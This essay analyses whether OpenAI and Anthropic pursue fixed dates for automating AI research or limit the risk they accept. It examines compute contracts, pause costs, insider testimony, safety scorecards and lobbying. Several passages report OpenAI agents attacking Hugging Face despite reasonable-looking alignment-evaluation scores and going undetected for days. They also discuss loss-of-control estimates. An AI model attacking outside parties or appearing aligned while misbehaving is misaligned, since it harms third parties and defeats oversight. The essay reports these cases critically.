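In October 2025, Altman said he expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Someone could predict that AI will automate research by 2028 and dread it, but OpenAI made it a goal and assigned staff and computers to reaching it. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the company had made building an automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

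OpenAI says it reached the first goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person only four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its researchers worked. As eWeek points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

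OpenAI defined the goal and measured its own progress, so it could probably have declared success a few months earlier or later. A company can meet a deadline this flexible without ever having to choose between it and safety.

OpenAI's automated researcher is supposed to work under human supervision, and the company promises to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", though it doesn't say what would be unacceptable. It sets a more specific condition for rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It says the decision to go ahead "must depend on our ability to preserve human control" and on informed democratic choices. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Safety could therefore delay the March 2028 goal, but OpenAI hasn't named a test result that would delay it.

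The unchanged date is also ambiguous. OpenAI believes that AI agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, so a company interested only in capability might have brought the date forward to 2027. OpenAI may have kept the date because it is using the time gained to be more careful, because the original date already assumed the speedup, or because it saw no advantage in announcing a new one.

Anthropic's public statements are closer to forecasts than to deadlines. The company writes in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*, Anthropic thinks large-scale automation of research could arrive as early as 2027 and plans stricter monitoring, security and outside evaluation for that stage. Google's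 Logan Kilpatrick also didn't set a deadline when he described seeing early signs of self-improvement.

But a company can pursue a goal without setting a date for it. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" (recursive self-improvement), and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer was adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

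Research has sped up much less than coding. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's AI development only doubled over a year. According to Boston 25 News, METR also said the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic withheld some details, and its co-founder McCandlish said publishing them could give others "a road map" for going faster.

Anthropic also sets a limit on automation. It doesn't expect that it could safely let Claude build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Infobae reports that the company is considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in charge. If Anthropic keeps to this limit, its target is to automate as much research as people can still supervise. The limit depends on what counts as meaningful oversight, and a company that expects to lose its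 business without automation has a strong reason to define that loosely.

Anthropic has no comparable limit on its pace. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. David Hsu, a professor at Wharton, told CBS News that the company wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

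### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Most of Anthropic's contracts for computing power are hard to get out of, unlike forecasts, which a company can revise freely. Published totals for these contracts range from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest figure, which thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal, covers cloud agreements over seven to ten years and seems to leave out the chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Using a confidential draft of the prospectus, Reuters counted at least $518 billion in deals with six partners, including those leases. About 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

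After Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals it named and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Almost half of the increase over Reuters' total is capacity on Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Most of the rest comes from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and from a bigger deal with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. (Fortune's count of $542 billion to $567 billion also includes the 2028–2031 capacity but starts from a smaller set of contracts, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.)

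Tom's Hardware's total combines minimum payments, spending ceilings and estimates. Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, was $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Eight days later it had risen to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These commitments run to 2045, so Anthropic's total probably includes long data centre agreements that the press counts missed.

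The table gives the deals that Tom's Hardware counted and the ways Anthropic can get out of them.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google and others, for later delivery | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivered 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
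| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only on a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | On a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On a breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
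| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On a breach or missed delivery; most of it also ends if Lambda can't lease a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only on a similar breach by AMD |

None of these exits depends on safety, although Anthropic could use the SpaceXAI notice period for any reason.

Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceXAI was worth nearly $45 billion in May 2026, at $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements and amendments had raised its ceiling to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity in December, according to Hindustan Times.

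Anthropic also began signing contracts for its own dedicated data centres around 30 September, so it was still adding computing power after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. This expansion could be consistent with a slowdown, because a company can use new machines to serve customers without building more capable models. But Anthropic will have far more computing power for research if it decides to speed up.

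OpenAI's best-known computing plan, Stargate, is similar in size at $500 billion. But OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA, so the two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. OpenAI says the computing power available to it has grown significantly since 2025.

### What a pause costs

If Anthropic left the machines it rents from SpaceXAI idle for two weeks, the pause would cost it the value of what they would have produced. The rent for those two weeks, about $1.4 billion at $3.1 billion a month, isn't an added cost because Anthropic would owe it even without a pause. But a fixed contract does make pausing more expensive, since the company can't save the rent while the machines are idle.

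Suppose two weeks of research on those machines is worth $2 billion to Anthropic (an invented figure). If Anthropic paid only for what it used, a two-week pause would lose $2 billion of research but save $1.4 billion in rent, for a net cost of $0.6 billion. Under a fixed contract, the same pause would cost the full $2 billion, so it would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than three times as much to be worthwhile.

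If Anthropic stopped a training run, it could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research, because it runs them all as a single pool. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, so a short pause in training might raise its revenue.

A developer can easily redirect its machines, as OpenAI did in August. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, and in the following week it cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. But it gave other models 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the cut and implies that total computing power for this kind of training fell by only about 2%. OpenAI therefore lost much less than it would have by leaving the machines idle, but its overall training also slowed much less than the 59.2% cut suggests.

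The SpaceXAI contract is also one of the easiest to leave. From early 2027, Anthropic could give notice and pay the full rate for the last 90 days, about $9 billion. But Musk's company might then use the machines for its own models. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on using its computing power for AI such as Grok 5 while renting some of it to outsiders. Under a relative risk rule, that possibility would be a reason for Anthropic to keep the machines.

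A long stop would be much more serious. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so its revenue has to grow by about half just to cover those deals. Usage-based sales provide 79% of that revenue, according to Observer, so customers who found a better model elsewhere could quickly spend less while most of Anthropic's bills stayed the same.

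Anthropic could pay those bills from its existing funds for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. It then raised about $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

Some of Anthropic's financing also penalises slow growth. UA.News reports that the company may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares, to help pay for the Broadcom leases. If it misses agreed revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would add almost $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. The lenders may then also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

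The commitments therefore do little to prevent a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks when most of these contracts were already in place. The commitments put much more pressure on a company considering a stop of a year or more. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic stopped alone for that long, it would have to find the money for computing power while its rivals released better models.

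### Other explanations for the spending

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic needs the machines for its customers. Its quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term capacity usually costs more. Any company that expected such growth to continue would sign long contracts, even if it had no interest in automating research.

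However, Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took no more than 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, while at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. The share for customers was low partly because serving them had become cheaper, and training produces the models that future customers will pay for. But Anthropic was turning customers away and could have sold them more of this capacity. Demand can therefore explain why it wants so many machines without fully explaining why it uses most of them for its own work.

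Companies may also announce deadlines to attract recruits and investors. Researchers and investors who believe OpenAI will automate AI research by March 2028 have a reason to join or invest now. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic would have to persuade investors that safety helps its business and doesn't slow its growth. If deadlines mainly serve this purpose, they are weak evidence of what a company would do when safety conflicts with its schedule. Missing the date would be embarrassing, but OpenAI could blame the difficulty of the research.

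A developer with a risk target might buy as much computing power as one without. If its safety methods improved, it would want to build a more capable model, and it couldn't if it had waited to order the machines. But it would also care about being able to cancel. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that training a larger model will be safe next year. It can rent the machines for 100 under a fixed contract or for 120 under one it can cancel for free.

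If the machines are useful only for training, the fixed contract costs 100 either way, while the flexible one costs 60 on average because the developer cancels half the time. A developer with a risk target should then choose the flexible contract. But if the developer could earn 90 by serving customers with the spare machines, the fixed contract would cost only 55 on average. All these figures are invented. Anthropic's fixed contracts are therefore weak evidence against a risk target as long as it has more customers than it can serve. They would be stronger evidence if demand weakened and Anthropic kept signing them. Its growth already slowed to 45% in the third quarter, about a third of the previous quarter's rate.

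### How to tell them apart

A contract with a safety exit would be strong evidence that a company limits the risk it will accept. For example, Anthropic could pay Google extra for the right to postpone deliveries by a year if outside evaluators found a new model unsafe to train. A company that intended to reach a capability target whatever the danger would have no reason to pay for this. The clause would have to cover more than a legal ban on the training, because even that company would want protection against a ban. The amount Anthropic would pay would also roughly indicate how likely it thought a long stop was.

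Outsiders could also look at how much computing power goes to safety. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, and the published estimates put safety research in the same category as research that makes models more capable. OpenAI has partly disclosed its own split for one period, 20 July to 6 August, when most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. That was just after the Hugging Face attack, when any company would have been making repairs. A developer with a risk target would keep giving more to safety as long as the danger kept rising, even without a scandal to respond to.

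The clearest test will come as March 2028 approaches, if OpenAI has a system that can do a researcher's job but little evidence that people can control it. OpenAI would put the system to work on time if it had a capability target, and wait if it had a risk target. A delay because the system didn't work well enough would fit either explanation, and outsiders might not be able to tell it from a delay over control. OpenAI could make the test much more informative by publishing beforehand what evidence of human control it requires and letting outside evaluators judge whether it has that evidence.

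## Insider testimony and audits of company promises

If OpenAI delays its automated researcher, its staff will be most likely to know whether safety was the reason. Several former employees of frontier developers have already described how those companies weigh danger against speed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily at the New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

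Coxon blamed a startup habit of moving fast and fixing things later. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports him saying that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". If he is right, the companies have sped up partly by dropping a safeguard. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he has no recent first-hand knowledge of its culture, but others can check his claim that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

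Turner said he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before they had finished their review. This is only Turner's account, and it concerns what a customer may do with AI, not whether a new model is safe. But it is an example of a company completing a deal without waiting for its own review.

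### Launch dates and testing time

The clearest account of a launch date taking priority over safety tests comes from The Washington Post, which reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week so it could launch the model in May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

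In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". It later called this "the wrong call", according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. More than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC about a shift from research towards products, and some described tighter deadlines and less safety testing. The Financial Times reported the same spring that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

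The critics and OpenAI are both partly right about testing time. Suppose one team takes two months on average to find a dangerous ability and has the same chance of finding it each day. The team has a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. If ten teams worked separately for that week, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would find it. So automation can replace some of the lost time, but only if the automated tests cover the right thing, and Kokotajlo's example suggests that they may not.

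A short test doesn't necessarily mean a company accepts a lot of catastrophic risk. GPT-4o was far weaker than the models of 2026, and a company with a strict limit might reasonably have spent little time testing it. But OpenAI chose the launch date before it had the results, so it was assuming that the risk was low.

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning in autumn 2026. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that its approach to safety starts with optimism about solving problems as they arise. He thinks the company kept working this way for too long. He couldn't recall a colleague there with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI responded that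 it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had recently done.

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi points out that Robinson's criticism is harder to dismiss because he is not especially worried about extinction. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

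OpenAI's usual defence is "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts that some lessons require experience, but objects to releasing models with known flaws, which he says speeds up shipping but not learning. The April 2025 release fits his description because testers had noticed the problem beforehand.

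### Why some insiders stay

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The table combines estimates from two of them with those from the council hearing.

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | "More likely than not" that people lose control |
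| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% for extinction |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | "Roughly one in three" for an AI takeover |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% for extinction |

Nanda calls his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Founders make the same argument for building AI, but it is more convincing from a safety researcher, whose resignation would probably do little to slow the company down and might leave it with worse safeguards.

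Whether Nanda is right depends partly on how his employer, Google DeepMind, decides how much risk to take. His work would achieve little if the company had a strict risk target, and the most if it had a capability target or was already going as fast as it could.

Paul Christiano seems to have made a similar choice. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He joined OpenAI's board the same month, presumably because he thought he could do more about the danger from there than from outside.

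Staff can also put pressure on a company from within. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure has a good record, partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. In November, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that some researchers at the two companies thought people would always be able to control AI, while others wanted all training of new models to stop.

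Irving doubts the companies' main excuse for continuing. He thinks they overstate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally.

### Who speaks and who doesn't

Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. It had also published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, and it broadly agrees with Coxon. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind pointed to the opposite bias, inviting viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

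Resignations have the same problem. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and only 2% of them think it is reckless (invented figures). That is 80 people, enough for one to resign every month for more than six years. Resignations are therefore weak evidence of what most of the staff believe.

Some former OpenAI employees risked large sums to criticise the company, which suggests that they are sincere. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, putting at risk about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's wealth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. William Saunders, a safety researcher, did sign but later spoke out, although he thought it might cost him millions. OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox exposed it, but former employees' silence while it was in force is not a sign that they approved of the company's conduct.

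Current staff may still have reason to keep quiet. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three call this a pretext and say OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage others from speaking either way.

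Employees who leave AI companies do not all have the same complaint. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week and suggested that it was hard to make sure principles really guided actions.

Ivan Vendrov left Anthropic in 2023 after about eight months. He thought the company was prioritizing products such as automated customer support, which would pay for bigger models and more research. He felt that this wasn't what mattered, but he couldn't win the argument with his colleagues, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. He also found the leaders open to criticism. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov warns that he is working from memory and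 held a junior role.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", or research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. By May 2024 both had left the company, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*, Leike said that safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

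The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If, for illustration, OpenAI's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI hadn't said how much the team would get each year, so in May 2024 it could still have kept its word by providing more later, although dissolving the team made that much less likely.

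Sutskever's team may have lost arguments over computing power because OpenAI's leaders preferred products to safety and were willing to accept more risk. It may also have lost them, whatever the company thought about risk, because Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI cut its safety research as a whole or moved the work to other teams.

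### Scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, although it had rushed the tests of GPT-4o and had not delivered the computing power it promised.

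The study scored companies on the evidence they published about a particular list of promises. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. Some of them may have had good security but published nothing about it, while a company with worse security could have scored higher by describing it in detail.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, since followed by a summer 2026 edition, the experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

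That low grade is more informative than the overall ranking. A company with a serious plan would want to show it to the graders, so the lack of a public plan probably means that the plan is weak or doesn't exist. But a grade doesn't measure how much risk a company accepts, because a company may get a D either for setting a loose limit or for not choosing one.

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral judge either. It also published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which attacks one of the two companies that received its highest grade, a C+. This doesn't make the index wrong, and hostility can't easily explain Anthropic's relatively good grade. But it shows that the institute itself doesn't treat a C+ as proof of adequate safety.

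A company's lobbying can also be compared with its promises. Amodei has called for authorities to be able to block unsafe training. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was quietly circulating a draft federal bill that set conditions for such an order. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally sign off on a detailed case and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin says it isn't clear that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year would be enough.

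Anthropic could reasonably worry that a government would use an easily obtained order to punish a company it disliked. But a developer with a definite limit on acceptable risk could write that limit into its bill, and the wording Wiblin quotes, "present or impending", refers to the harm's timing, not its likelihood.

### A loose standard or none

Insiders have made similar complaints about safety for years. In a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, an employee of an unnamed laboratory blamed its "lax approach to safety" on a wish not to slow down, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. Robinson's 2026 account is similar. These accounts may suggest that the companies consistently apply a loose standard.

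If a company takes the same amount of care while its models become more dangerous, the risk rises. A company with even a loose risk target would have become stricter as its models improved. Robinson and Achiam both say OpenAI's practices fell behind. OpenAI tightened them sharply in the summer of 2026, but mostly after its agents had attacked other companies.

This is more consistent with a company that fixes the failures it can see than with one that holds the chance of catastrophe at a particular level. Robinson wrote much of OpenAI's framework, so he would probably have known if the company had such a level. He describes confidence that it can deal with problems as they come up. That approach can work when a model flatters its users, because the company can withdraw the model, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

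The evidence suggests that OpenAI has had no steady standard for catastrophic risk, though it may now be developing one. The evidence about Anthropic is too limited to support the same conclusion. Coxon's testimony is recent but general, Vendrov knew the company when it was much smaller, and the staff who spoke to Axios disagreed about how dangerous the models are.
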